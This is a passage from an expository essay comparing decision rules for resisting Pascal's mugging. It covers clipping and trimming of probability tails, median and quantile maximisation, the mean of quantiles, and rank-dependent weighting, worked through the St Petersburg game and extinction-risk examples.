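The trouble comes from removing whole outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas say that a payoff straddling the edge of a tail should fall partly inside it, and Kosonen's formal definition includes this rule. The agent removes exactly ε of probability from each end, dividing an outcome where necessary. From the top of A, it removes the 0.01 chance of $100 and subtracts 0.02 from the chance of $10. From the top of B, it removes the 0.02 chance of $100 and subtracts 0.01 from the chance of $10. At the bottom of each lottery, it subtracts 0.03 from the chance of getting nothing. Both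 lotteries then have a 0.48 chance of $10 out of a remaining probability of 0.94, so both are worth about 5.11. The agent breaks the tie by ordinary expected utility and chooses B.

### Both operators as areas

The quantile function makes the relation between clipping and trimming easy to see. The clipped expectation is

εQ(ε) + ∫ Q(p) dp + εQ(1−ε), with the integral running from ε to 1−ε,

and the trimmed expectation is

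(1/(1−2ε)) ∫ Q(p) dp, with the same limits.

The integral is the area above the middle section of the line. Clipping adds a rectangle of width ε at each end. Trimming leaves out these rectangles and divides the area by the length of the middle section. If an outcome's stretch of the line ends exactly at ε, Q(ε) is the height just before the step and Pruss's t is the height just after it, so the first formula matches his rule only if t replaces Q(ε).

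Statisticians have long clipped and trimmed data, and they call clipping Winsorizing. *Cramér type large deviations for trimmed L-statistics* (2015) gives the quantile function of a Winsorized variable, which matches the original function between the two cuts and stays constant beyond them. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) defines the trimmed mean of a distribution through the quantile function and allows a different cut at each end. For a sample of data, *Fundamentals of non-parametric statistical inference for integrated quantiles* (2025) shows that the integral of the quantile function between the cuts equals the trimmed mean multiplied by the share of the data that remains, plus small corrections where a cut falls partway through an observation. These corrections serve the same purpose as Kosonen's divided outcomes.

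Statisticians trim partly because extreme observations may be errors. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* relates the trimmed mean of data that an adversary has tampered with to the trimmed mean of the clean data, provided that trimming removes at least as many points from each end as the adversary could have changed. An agent facing the Mugging cannot use this justification, because the numbers in the case are stipulated and so contain no errors to remove.

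### The test cases

If an agent accepts the Mugging, the line has a height of −5 everywhere except in its last 10⁻²⁰. As long as ε is at least 10⁻²⁰, the height is −5 at both cuts and everywhere between them, so the clipped and trimmed expectations of accepting are both −5. Refusing is worth 0, so the agent refuses, however large the prize is.

In the St Petersburg game, let ε be 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The chance of winning more than 1,024 units is exactly 2⁻¹⁰, so the upper cut falls at 1,024. Clipping the lower end changes nothing, because half of all games pay the minimum of 2. Each of the first ten outcomes contributes one unit to the expectation. The remaining outcomes have a total probability of 2⁻¹⁰ and are clipped to 1,024, so together they contribute one more unit, giving a clipped value of 11.

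An agent that trims the game ignores every outcome after the tenth toss and 2⁻¹⁰ of the probability of winning 2. The remaining area is about 9.998, and dividing it by 1 − 2⁻⁹ gives about 10.02. Halving ε adds about one unit to either value. Kosonen's sum gives 12 when ε is exactly 2⁻¹⁰, because she counts a level whose probability equals ε, but it gives 11 when ε is slightly higher.

### Near the threshold

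The two operators differ most for probabilities slightly above ε. The following table gives the value under each operator of a gamble that pays either 100 units or nothing, with ε = 0.01.

| Chance of winning 100 | Expected utility | Clipped | Trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 9.18 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 2 | 1.02 |
| 0.011 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the chance of winning is 0.02, the winning stretch runs from 0.98 to 1. The upper cut falls at 0.99, where the height is 100, so clipping leaves the value at 2. Trimming removes the half of the winning stretch above the cut, so the value becomes 0.01 × 100 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.02.

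As the chance falls towards 0.01, the clipped value falls towards 1 and then drops to zero at 0.01, while the trimmed value falls continuously to zero. An agent that clips gives full weight to every chance in the table above the threshold, but a tiny revision to one probability can make a lottery worthless. Trimming avoids this jump by undervaluing chances that are small but not negligible. For example, the lottery with a 2% chance loses about half its value.

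The smoothness of trimming is also less useful when the stakes are very high. Suppose the Mugging's prize of 10³⁰ had a probability slightly above ε. An agent that trims would accept once the probability exceeded ε by more than about 5 × 10⁻³⁰. No real agent can estimate probabilities that precisely, so in practice its choice would change almost as abruptly as a clipping agent's.

Neither operator prevents fanatical choices when the probability is above the threshold. In Beckstead and Thomas's example, the threshold is 0.00001, and an agent that uses tail discounting will still give up any sure payoff for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough one. They see little difference between this choice and taking the same gamble at a probability of 0.00001.

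When the devil offers ever longer life at ever lower odds, both operators rank the 4,602nd deal highest if ε is 0.01 and utility is measured in years of life. That deal has just over a 1% chance of success, so an agent who follows either operator will very probably die at once. A smaller ε makes the result worse, because the agent keeps accepting deals until its chance of living has almost fallen to ε.

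A similar limit appears in the theory of moral uncertainty, which concerns how to act when one is unsure which ethical theory is true. One proposal is to average the theories' evaluations of each option, weighted by the agent's confidence in each theory. A theory in which the agent has very little confidence can then determine the choice if its evaluations are extreme enough. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) proves that trimming the evaluations prevents this for theories whose share of the agent's confidence is no greater than the trimmed share. Trimming does not prevent it for theories with a larger share.

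Just below the threshold, the agent errs in the opposite direction, which Beckstead and Thomas call threshold timidity. Suppose one gamble could create 10⁸⁰ good lives, with a probability one trillionth of a per cent below the threshold, and another could create a single life, with a probability one trillionth of a per cent above it. Tail discounting and clipping both rank the first gamble no higher than the second. When the outcomes are disasters, an agent close to the threshold would rather face a slightly smaller chance of an enormously worse one. Beckstead and Thomas find this result untenable.

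### Why neither operator prefers a dominated lottery

Suppose that lottery A stochastically dominates lottery B. Then, for every utility level x, A is at most as likely as B to yield x or less. At any point p on the line, A yields Q_A(p) or less with probability at least p, by definition, so B does too. Since Q_B(p) is the lowest level that B stays at or below with probability at least p, Q_B(p) ≤ Q_A(p) at every point.

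Clipping and trimming both take a weighted sum of the line's heights, with non-negative weights that are the same for every lottery. A's line is nowhere below B's, so A's total is at least as large. Beckstead and Thomas reach the same conclusion about tail discounting by writing it as an extreme case of a theory that reweights probabilities.

The proof shows only that A does not score lower than B. The scores can be equal, because A's line may be higher than B's only in the part that the agent flattens or removes. For example, the free ticket with a negligible chance of a million dollars scores 0, the same as no ticket. Strict stochastic dominance requires the agent to prefer the ticket, so the agent needs a tie-break to satisfy it. Kosonen breaks ties by ordinary expected utility, which works whenever the expectations are finite, because a line that is never lower and is higher somewhere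 has a larger total area beneath it.

The operators can rank some games with infinite expectations without a tie-break. The Petrograd game, which always pays one unit more than the St Petersburg game, has a clipped value of 12 and a trimmed value of about 11.02 when ε is 2⁻¹⁰, so either operator ranks it above the St Petersburg game. A game that pays the extra unit only if the first head comes after the twentieth toss also dominates the St Petersburg game, but has the same clipped and trimmed values. Both games have infinite expected utility, so Kosonen's tie-break leaves them tied.

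Like lexical discounting, this tie-break allows fanaticism again when two options are otherwise equal, and it does not help when one option almost dominates another. For example, if cancer is the worst possible outcome and its probability is tiny, it falls in the left tail, and an agent will still choose a more dangerous playground paint that costs a penny less.

### Small changes in large risks

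An agent that clips or trims can still give weight to an action that changes a probability very slightly. Suppose that the chance of human extinction is 0.1, and that survival would mean 12 trillion future lives. Count extinction as 0 and each future life as 1, and let ε be 0.01. When the outcomes are ordered from worst to best on a line from 0 to 1, the step from extinction to survival comes at 0.1, between the cuts at 0.01 and 0.99. A policy that lowers the risk by 10⁻⁹ moves the step to the left by 10⁻⁹. This raises both the clipped value and the expected value by 12,000 lives, and the trimmed value by about 12,200.

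The Mugging and the extinction case both involve a tiny change in probability. In the Mugging, the change adds a new step at the end of the line, while in the extinction case it widens a step that already covers most of the line. State discounting treats the two cases alike, because the extinction policy makes a difference only in a state with a probability of 10⁻⁹, and an agent that ignores improbable states will ignore that one.

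In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen calls this the strongest of three arguments from probability discounting against longtermism, the view that the far future matters most. She replies with a case in which an asteroid is approaching and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it, at a small cost. Firing enough of them will probably stop the asteroid. But someone who discounts states finds that firing their own system almost certainly makes no difference, so if everyone discounts this way, nobody fires. Someone who clips or trims the whole distribution of outcomes counts the small reduction in risk, as long as the risk itself does not fall in a tail.

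Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, also rejects the other two arguments, which raise the question of what falls in a tail. One is that extinction is too improbable to count. Kosonen answers that tail discounting removes extreme outcomes, and near-term extinction may not be extreme. The future could be better than extinction, or worse if the suffering of humans and animals outweighs everything good in it. If both possibilities have probabilities above the threshold, extinction lies between the tails and counts in full, even if its probability is minute. She puts the chance that an asteroid wipes out humanity in the next 100 years at 1 in 15 billion. If the chance of a future worse than extinction were 10%, extinction by asteroid would lie about a tenth of the way along the line of outcomes from worst to best.

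The answer depends on a real chance of a terrible future. For an optimist who is almost certain that any future with people in it will be good, extinction is the worst outcome. If its probability is below ε, the optimist clips it and spends nothing on preventing it. A pessimist who gives extinction the same probability, but fears something worse, would pay to prevent it if survival were still good on average. Oddly, the prospect of a worse future makes a person more willing to protect humanity from an asteroid. Kosonen also considers the objection that a rule that still counts such tiny risks misses the point of discounting. One could instead measure each option's outcomes against what would happen otherwise, which would put a large difference with a tiny probability in the tail.

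The remaining argument concerns the upper cut. Space settlement and digital minds could make the future enormously populous, but if they are improbable enough, an agent that trims will leave them out. Kosonen asks whether enough future lives remain for work on extinction to compete with distributing bednets against malaria, which she takes to save 2.5 lives for $10,000. Her figures for the same sum are:

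| Use of $10,000 | Reduction in the risk of catastrophe over 100 years | Future lives needed to match bednets |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 83,000 trillion |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion |
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion |

If 11 billion people live on Earth at any time, for 80 years each, then 87,000 more years would mean about 12 trillion lives. That is enough for AI safety, but pandemic prevention would need about 900,000 years and asteroid detection about 600 million. The figure for AI assumes that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as extinction and that a billion dollars would reduce that chance by a hundredth.

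Very long futures contribute little to the result for AI safety. If extinction risk stayed at about 0.38% a year, humanity would last another 265 years on average, which Kosonen calculates is just long enough for AI safety to match bednets. About 264 of those expected years fall within the next 2,000 years, and the chance of surviving all 2,000 is about 1 in 2,000. The upper cut would therefore remove almost none of the expected future, even with Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000.

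## The median, other quantiles and averages of quantiles

As ε grows, clipping and trimming leave less and less of the line's middle section untouched. When ε reaches one half, only the midpoint remains, and its height is the median. An agent can rank lotteries by this height alone, or by the height at some other fixed point τ between 0 and 1:

V(L) = Q(τ).

Such an agent does no averaging at all.

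### Ranking by a single quantile

Accepting the Mugging has a median of −5, because the line stays at −5 until its last 10⁻²⁰. Refusing has a median of 0, so the agent refuses however large the prize is. The St Petersburg game has a median of 2, since half of all games pay 2. Any number from 2 to 4 splits the probability evenly, and Q(0.5) is the lowest. The blog post *Median Expectation & Robust Utility* (2013) takes the highest utility that the agent has at least an even chance of reaching, which makes the game worth 4. An agent with τ = 0.9 values the game at 16, and one with τ = 0.999 values it at 1,024.

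A lottery can have quantiles even if it has no expectation. The Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve, but its tails shrink so slowly that the possible gains contribute +∞ to the expectation and the possible losses −∞, so it has no mean. Its median is 0, because it is symmetrical about 0. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) counts it as an advantage of quantiles that they exist however heavy the tails are.

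The rule needs only an ordering of outcomes from worst to best. In *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, the economist Charles Manski (1986) proved that any transformation of the utilities that preserves their order also preserves the rule's ranking of lotteries. Because the rule works without numerical utilities, it largely avoids the familiar objection, raised by the blog post's first commenter, that utilities are only the numbers whose expectation an agent maximises.

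But an agent that uses only an ordering of outcomes cannot weigh the size of a gain against the size of a loss. Among Kosonen's charities, it prefers the one that saves a single life for certain to the one with a 1% chance of saving 1,000, and it would still prefer it if the second had a 49% chance of saving a billion.

Choosing a different τ only changes which gains and losses the agent ignores. It ignores any gain whose probability is at most 1 − τ and any loss whose probability is below τ. To notice a 2% chance of a great gain, it needs a τ above 0.98, and it will then ignore a 97% chance of disaster. An agent that clips or trims can notice both, because it takes account of the whole middle of the distribution.

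### The economists' results

Manski's 1988 article, which began as a working paper, was the first published account of the rule. It shows that the rule never ranks a dominated lottery above the one that dominates it, though it often ranks the two equally. For example, a free ticket with a 49% chance of a million dollars has the same median as no ticket.

Manski suggests breaking ties with a second quantile, then a third, and so on. If the sequence runs through 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 3/8 and so forth, any lottery that dominates another is eventually ranked above it. This tie-break also treats small probabilities differently from one based on expected utility. Suppose again that an agent must give up 5 units for either a 10⁻⁶ chance of 10¹⁵ units or a 10⁻²⁰ chance of 10³⁰. Under lexical discounting, the agent chose the second gamble. Under Manski's rule, the agent chooses the first, because the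 sequence reaches a quantile in the top 10⁻⁶ of the distribution long before it reaches one in the top 10⁻²⁰.

He also shows that τ measures the agent's attitude to risk. He calls one lottery riskier than another if its line is lower up to some point and higher after that, and he proves that agents with a higher τ are more willing to take the riskier lottery. In the Mugging, the lines for accepting and refusing cross at 1 − 10⁻²⁰, so an agent pays only if its τ is above that point.

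A related rule in the same paper fixes a critical level of utility and maximises the probability of exceeding it. It also needs only an ordering of outcomes, but it does not resist the mugger. If the critical level is 100 units, accepting the mugger's offer gives a 10⁻²⁰ chance of exceeding it and refusing gives none, so the agent pays.

Christopher Chambers derived the quantile rule from axioms in 2009, which Manski had not done. *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek, 2010) summarises his result as showing that quantiles are essentially the only rules that use just an ordering and never prefer a dominated lottery. According to *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope* (2026), the proof relies on ordinal covariance, which means that if an increasing function transforms every utility, the same function must transform the lottery's value. Manski's other rule lacks this property because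 it scores a lottery by a probability instead of a utility level. Chambers's theorem rules out a compromise between the median and the mean that still needs only an ordering.

Rostek derives both τ and an agent's probabilities from the agent's choices. Under her central axiom, every option has a pivotal event. The agent is indifferent to changes in what happens outside that event, provided that the better outcomes stay at least as good as the pivotal one and the worse outcomes stay no better than it. For a median maximiser who accepts the Mugging, the pivotal event is that the mugger fails to deliver, so the size of the prize has no effect. Rostek proves that preferences satisfy her five axioms exactly when the agent maximises some quantile. The choices then determine τ uniquely, and also determine the probabilities unless τ is 0 or 1.

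A median maximiser's probabilities are hard to infer from its preferences. Decision theorists usually infer that an agent thinks one event more likely than another if it would rather have a prize depend on the first. But a median maximiser that gives two events probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 does not care which of them wins the prize, because neither probability reaches one half. It prefers the first only if a third, disjoint event also wins the prize and raises the total chance above one half for the first event but not for the second. If the third event has a probability of 0.25, for example, the totals are 0.55 and 0.45.

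Later work extended the rule to choices over time. *Implicit quantile preferences of the Fed and the Taylor rule* (2025) credits Luciano de Castro and Antonio Galvao with a dynamically consistent version in 2019 and with axioms for it in 2022.

These theorems characterise a quantile maximiser's preferences, but they don't show that anyone should have them. Manski says he does not think his rules are superior to expected utility. Rostek advises against using quantiles where the spread of outcomes matters, because a quantile maximiser has no general reason to diversify.

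### Medians of whole policies

The online proposals had a more practical aim, which was to design an agent that refuses the mugger but otherwise behaves sensibly. In *Against Expected Utility*, Houshalter, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, argues that maximising expected utility makes sense for an agent that takes infinitely many bets, because its luck evens out. Real agents take finitely many, so Houshalter thinks they should prefer the option that does best in most possible worlds, which Houshalter identifies with the one that has the highest median.

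The two are not the same. Suppose that lotteries A and B are independent:

| Lottery | Worse outcome | Better outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 with probability 0.49 | 10 with probability 0.51 | 10 |
| B | 9 with probability 0.51 | 20 with probability 0.49 | 9 |

A has the higher median. But B pays more than A about 74% of the time, and it never pays less than 9.

Houshalter proposes that the agent choose a complete policy for its whole life, to keep its decisions consistent with one another. Armstrong (2015), in *Median utility rather than mean?*, makes the same proposal and claims that the more choices an agent faces, the closer such a policy comes to maximising expected utility. His argument rests on a bound. If U is the utility that a policy yields, then

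|mean − median| ≤ E|U − median| ≤ E|U − mean|.

The first inequality holds because the gap between the mean and the median is the average of U − median, in which positive and negative differences partly cancel. The second holds because the median minimizes the average distance from U. The right-hand side is the mean absolute deviation, which is never larger than the standard deviation.

Over many independent bets of similar size, the mean of the total gain grows faster than the standard deviation, so the median moves closer to the mean in relative terms. For example, a median maximiser offered a single bet that costs 1 unit and pays 20 with probability 0.1 refuses it, since the agent would probably lose. If the agent expects seven such offers, accepting them all gives it a 52% chance of winning at least once, so that policy has a median gain of 13. With a hundred offers, the median and mean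 gains are both 100.

The bound is not very informative about the Mugging. Accepting has a mean of about 10¹⁰ and a median of −5, but its mean absolute deviation is about 2 × 10¹⁰, so the bound allows a larger gap than the one that exists. Armstrong acknowledges that repetition would eventually close the gap. The agent would start paying if it expected about 7 × 10¹⁹ independent muggings, roughly one a second for 160 times the age of the universe. He thinks the agent should pay in that case, because it would probably win.

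One commenter objected that variances can be infinite, so outcomes need not stabilize as choices accumulate. Armstrong replied that the mean absolute deviation is finite whenever the mean exists. That preserves the bound, but the deviation may still be enormous. Cauchy-distributed bets have no mean, and the average of a thousand of them is as widely spread as a single one.

### Seat belts and catastrophes

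Armstrong's test case is a seat belt that is very slightly inconvenient to fasten and prevents a rare fatal accident. He assumes that dying is worse than any number of these small inconveniences. Suppose the risk is one in a million per journey and the agent will make 400,000 journeys. If it never wears the belt, it has about a 33% chance of being killed. Its median outcome is then to survive without any of the inconvenience, so it never wears the belt.

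Armstrong calls this result ridiculous and blames it on looking at seat belts in isolation. People also decide whether to look before crossing the road, whether to smoke and how close to walk to the edge of a tall building. An agent that faced 2 million such choices, each with a one-in-a-million risk of death, would have an 86% chance of dying if it took no precautions. A median maximiser would therefore have to take about 1.3 million of the precautions to keep the risk below one half. With 20 million choices it would take about 97% of them, while an expected utility maximiser would take them all. The two agents would make almost the same choices, but the median maximiser would still accept a risk of death just under 50%.

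This figure can be lower if the same precautions also prevent lesser harms. Suppose they prevent serious injuries, and the risk of either injury or death is ten times the risk of death alone. An agent that keeps its chance of any serious harm just under 50% then has about a 7% chance of dying. Including light injuries would lower that chance further, especially if two injuries are worse than one.

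This defence works only for dangers that share their precautions with more common, milder ones, so it doesn't cover a catastrophe with a cause of its own. Another commenter imagined a policy that leads to one pony, two ponies or the conversion of the universe into paperclips. If the chances are 41% for one pony, 10% for two ponies and 49% for paperclips, the median outcome is one pony. In the earlier extinction example, where survival means 12 trillion future lives, the median is 12 trillion whether the risk of extinction is 0.1 or zero. A median maximiser would therefore not give up a single life to remove that risk, whereas an agent that clips with ε = 0.01 gives weight to a reduction of one in a billion.

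Armstrong accepts that some rare outcomes deserve more weight than the median gives them. He suggests adding hypothetical choices to the agent's list, so that it plans as if it faced such dangers more often. The result depends on which choices the agent's designer adds, and Armstrong offers no rule for selecting them.

### The mean of several quantiles

Armstrong (2015), in *Mean of quantiles*, looks for a compromise between the median and the mean. He first considers averaging the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile. He then generalises this to the n − 1 points that divide the line into n equal parts:

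Mₙ = [Q(1/n) + Q(2/n) + … + Q((n−1)/n)] ÷ (n − 1).

When n is 2, this is the median. For the lottery that pays 0, 10 and 100 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, whose expected utility is 24, the values are:

| n | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mₙ | 10 | 6.67 | 15.56 | 23.23 | 23.92 |

Armstrong asked whether Mₙ always tends to the mean when the mean exists. A commenter showed that it does, because the sum approximates the area under the quantile function, which equals the expected utility. The commenter proved this equality by substituting p = F(u), where F(u) is the probability of getting u or less.

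The approximation still works when the line has tall, narrow steps at its ends. Since Q never decreases, the sum of the n − 1 heights, divided by n, lies between the area from 0 to 1 − 1/n and the area from 1/n to 1. Both areas tend to the mean as n grows, and dividing by n − 1 instead of n does not change the limit.

Because of this convergence, the agent pays the mugger if n is large enough. The highest point the agent consults is 1 − 1/n, which lies in the winning stretch of the Mugging only if n is greater than 10²⁰. For n up to 10²⁰, all the points have a height of −5 and the agent refuses. When n is just above 10²⁰, one point has a height of 10³⁰, so Mₙ jumps to about 10¹⁰ and the agent pays. The choice of n therefore sets a threshold of 1/n, much like ε in clipping.

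Because of the gaps between the points, the agent can ignore some changes in probability and greatly overvalue others, which clipping avoids. With n = 100, a 1.1% chance of a prize and a 1.9% chance of the same prize both cover only the point at 0.99, so the agent values them equally. If the risk of extinction is exactly 0.1, lowering it by 10⁻⁹ raises the quantile at that point from 0 to 12 trillion lives. M₁₀₀ then rises by about 121 billion lives, although the expected gain is 12,000. If the risk were 0.105, the same reduction would make no difference. A larger n makes these jumps smaller and more frequent, but it also lowers the threshold.

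A commenter asked Armstrong what makes one compromise between the median and the mean better than another. Houshalter answered that the choice is partly subjective, because there is no objective way to reduce a whole distribution to one number. The choice of n is therefore as arbitrary as the choice of ε.

### Lotteries without a mean

Armstrong's second question was whether the limit of Mₙ could serve as a mean for distributions that lack one. In the St Petersburg game, Mₙ is 10.01 when n is 1,024 and grows by about 1 each time n doubles, so the limit is infinite, like the expectation. For the Cauchy distribution, the quantile at any p is the negative of the quantile at 1 − p, so the quantiles cancel in pairs. Mₙ is therefore 0 for every n, and its limit is also 0.

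A more familiar way to get 0 is the Cauchy principal value, which averages only the utilities between −y and y and then lets y grow without limit. Armstrong points out that his method instead cuts the same probability from each end. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran has applied two related ideas to decision theory. His 2008 proposal, weak expectation, is the number that a player's average winnings almost certainly approach over many plays. The Cauchy distribution has no weak expectation, because its averages do not converge. *The unexpected value of the future* (Wilkinson 2022) explains that Easwaran's 2014 proposal uses principal values only if they are stable, meaning that they do not depend on where the utility scale has its zero.

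A two-sided version of the St Petersburg game shows why he needs this condition. The player wins or loses 2ⁿ, each with probability 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹. The principal value is 0, because the gains and losses cancel. If every outcome improves by 1, the value should rise to 1. But each large loss is now slightly smaller than the matching gain, so the cutoff y reaches the loss first as it grows. The average keeps dropping from 1 to about ½ and back, so it never converges. Cutting by probability gives 1, because it depends only on the order of the outcomes.

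Two lotteries held together are not always worth the sum of their separate values, although Armstrong also hoped that his values would add up as means do. Let X have a Cauchy distribution, and let Y equal X when X is positive and 1/X when X is negative. The reciprocal of a Cauchy variable also has a Cauchy distribution, so X and Y are each worth 0. Their sum is worth −(2 ln 2)/π, or about −0.44, because X and Y have their large gains together but their large losses separately, so the gains and losses no longer cancel.

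Wilkinson develops a similar idea under the name of invariant value:

IV(L) = lim ∫ Q(p) dp, with the integral running from ε to 1 − ε as ε tends to 0.

This is the limit of the trimmed expectation as the agent trims less and less. Wilkinson also discusses Colyvan's relative expectation, which compares two lotteries by averaging the difference between their heights at each point. It can settle a comparison that the earlier operators left tied. For example, it ranks a St Petersburg game that pays an extra unit whenever the first head comes after the twentieth toss above the ordinary game, by 2⁻²⁰.

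Wilkinson wants these tools because he thinks the value of humanity's future may have no expectation. In his model, civilisation spreads into isolated clusters that multiply and die out independently, and life across all of them may turn out good or bad on average. The probability density of a total value v then falls in proportion to |v|⁻³ᐟ², too slowly for a mean to exist. If good and bad futures are equally likely, the invariant value is 0. If good futures are even slightly more likely, surviving is infinitely better than extinction, and even a tiny reduction in extinction risk outweighs any guaranteed benefit. He accepts this as what risk neutrality requires.

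*Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord 2025) gives lotteries such as the St Petersburg game infinite values that agents can still compare. Ord uses the hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers with infinite and infinitely small ones. If ω is a particular infinite number, the St Petersburg game is worth log₂ ω, rounded down, and a 50% chance of playing it is worth half as much. This resembles Mₙ, which is close to log₂ n for the same game. Ord's method gives the Cauchy distribution a mean of 0. He notes that doubling every utility does not always exactly double the value under this method, and suggests integrating the quantile function instead.

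These extensions don't change the result in the Mugging, because its expectation is finite. Accepting still has an expected value of about 10¹⁰, so the agent pays. Ord acknowledges that his theory is fanatical, since it ranks any finite chance of an infinitely valuable outcome above every finite good. His best guess is that the remedy lies in limits on what people can be morally required to do, which might sometimes permit them to choose the worse option.

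## Averages that reweight probabilities or outcomes

Clipping, trimming and the median all ignore part of the distribution. A gentler operator keeps every outcome in the average but makes improbable gains count for gradually less. Economists and philosophers have proposed several such operators, mostly to account for ordinary caution rather than to address Pascal's mugging.

### Weighting by rank

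A rank-dependent rule adds up utility level by level, as Kosonen's stochastic discounting does, but first puts the probability of reaching each level through a function r. For a lottery with utilities u₁ < u₂ < u₃ and so on,

V(L) = u₁ + r(P(U ≥ u₂)) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P(U ≥ u₃)) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the value is the expected utility. If r(p) = p², the lottery that pays 0, 10 and 100 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 is worth 0.36 × 10 + 0.04 × 90 = 7.2, instead of its expected utility of 24. An outcome's weight now depends on its rank, so the worst 1% of the line receives 1.99% of the total weight and the best 1% receives 0.01%.

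The philosopher Lara Buchak developed risk-weighted expected utility in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She counts it among the rank-dependent theories, with John Quiggin's anticipated utility (1982) and Menahem Yaari's dual theory (1987). Yaari's theory leaves amounts of money unchanged and represents the agent's attitude to risk entirely through the weights.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy motivates the idea with a coffee drinker who enjoys a second cup as much as the first, but still prefers one cup for certain to a coin toss between none and two. Expected utility theory can fit this preference only by giving the second cup less utility than the first. With r(p) = p², both cups keep the same utility, and the coin toss is worth half a cup because the 1/2 chance of two cups gets a weight of 1/4.

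Some common preferences fit no utility function. In a problem Maurice Allais devised, most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. They also prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If u($0) = 0, the first preference requires 0.1 × u($5m) to be greater than 0.11 × u($1m), and the second requires it to be smaller. Both preferences are consistent with r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for $0, $1 million and $5 million. The 10% chance of $5 million then scores 0.02 and the 11% chance of $1 million scores 0.0121, while the certain $1 million scores 1 and its alternative scores 0.9901.

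If an agent's preferences satisfy Buchak's axioms, they determine its probabilities and risk function uniquely, and its utilities up to the choice of zero and unit. The agent does not maximise the plain expectation of these utilities, which also gives her theory an answer to the complaint that utilities are only the numbers whose expectation an agent maximises.

### What a small chance is worth

Under any rank-dependent rule, a gamble that yields U with probability p and nothing otherwise is worth r(p)U. If r(p) is above zero, the gamble is better than a sure payoff of u once U exceeds u/r(p). The agent is therefore still fanatical, but requires a larger U.

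In the Mugging, accepting a prize of U scores −5 + r(10⁻²⁰) × (U + 5). The prize at which the agent starts to pay depends on r:

| r(p) | Weight of a 10⁻²⁰ chance | Prize needed |
|---|---|---|
| p | 10⁻²⁰ | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| p² | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 5 × 10⁴⁰ |
| p³ | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 5 × 10⁶⁰ |
| e^(1−1/p) | a decimal point followed by about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ zeros | a number with about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ digits |

An agent that squares probabilities therefore refuses the standard prize of 10³⁰ but accepts 10⁴¹. The last function in the table shrinks small probabilities drastically, but prizes written in the arrow notation Yudkowsky uses easily overcome it. A tower of five threes, 3↑↑5, is already large enough.

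So with unbounded utility, a rank-dependent rule avoids fanaticism only if r(p) is zero for some positive p. Since r never decreases, it is also zero for every smaller probability, and the highest probability at which it stays zero is a threshold. Making r rise smoothly from that point helps no more than smoothing did with trimming.

*Risk and Rationality* does not allow such a flat stretch, because its theory assumes that r is continuous and strictly increasing, according to *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014). The encyclopedia's formulation requires only that r never decrease, which permits one. An advantage of the stricter condition is that an agent prefers a free ticket with a minute chance of a million dollars to no ticket, without a tie-break. But the agent prefers the ticket because r gives that minute chance some weight, and the mugger can exploit any positive weight. With unbounded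 utility, then, a rank-dependent rule that values every free ticket cannot resist every mugger.

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, considers whether Buchak's theory could stop an extreme moral theory from dictating the choices of someone who barely believes it. He thinks Buchak's theory has serious difficulty with fanaticism even when the uncertainty is about ordinary facts. In *Risk and Rationality*, Buchak concedes the difficulty for the St Petersburg game, but calls a bound on utility ad hoc.

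### The St Petersburg game with squared probabilities

Squaring the probabilities looks like a success when applied to the original game. The player is certain to win at least 2, has a 1/2 chance of at least 4, a 1/4 chance of at least 8, and so on. The value is

2 + ¼ × 2 + 1/16 × 4 + 1/64 × 8 + … = 2 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 3.

Now let the game pay 4ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ. The increases become 12, 48, 192 and so on, and the value is

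4 + ¼ × 12 + 1/16 × 48 + 1/64 × 192 + … = 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 + … = ∞.

Cubing the probabilities gives this game a finite value, but a game that pays 8ⁿ still has an infinite one. If r(p) = p^γ, a game that pays bⁿ has a finite value only when b is less than 2^γ. For any r that is positive at every positive probability, prizes can grow fast enough to make the value infinite. The chance of at least k tails before the first head is 2⁻ᵏ, so if the kth tail raises the prize by 1/r(2⁻ᵏ), each tail adds one unit to the value.

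People seem to distort probabilities in a way that makes them more vulnerable to Pascal's mugging. Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992 as a description of real choices, is also rank-dependent, but it gives small probabilities extra weight. Blavatskyy (2005) points out in *Back to the St. Petersburg Paradox?* that if people value x dollars at x^α and weight a small probability p at about p^γ, the St. Petersburg game has a finite value only if α is less than γ. Tversky and Kahneman estimated α at 0.88 and γ at 0.61, which makes the value infinite. Only two of the eight experimental studies that Blavatskyy lists produced estimates that make it finite.

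Rieger and Wang (2006), in *Cumulative prospect theory and the St. Petersburg paradox*, found that the problem also arises for lotteries with finite expected payoffs. For example, a game that pays 1.8ⁿ dollars has an expectation of $9, but its subjective value is infinite under Tversky and Kahneman's estimates. This happens because the weighting curve is infinitely steep at zero, which gives too much weight to very unlikely payoffs. Rieger and Wang suggest a curve with a finite slope at zero, which gives a finite value to every lottery with a finite expectation. This repairs the theory as a description of gamblers but doesn't prevent fanaticism, since the plain r(p) = p also has a finite slope at zero.

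### Threats and heavy tails

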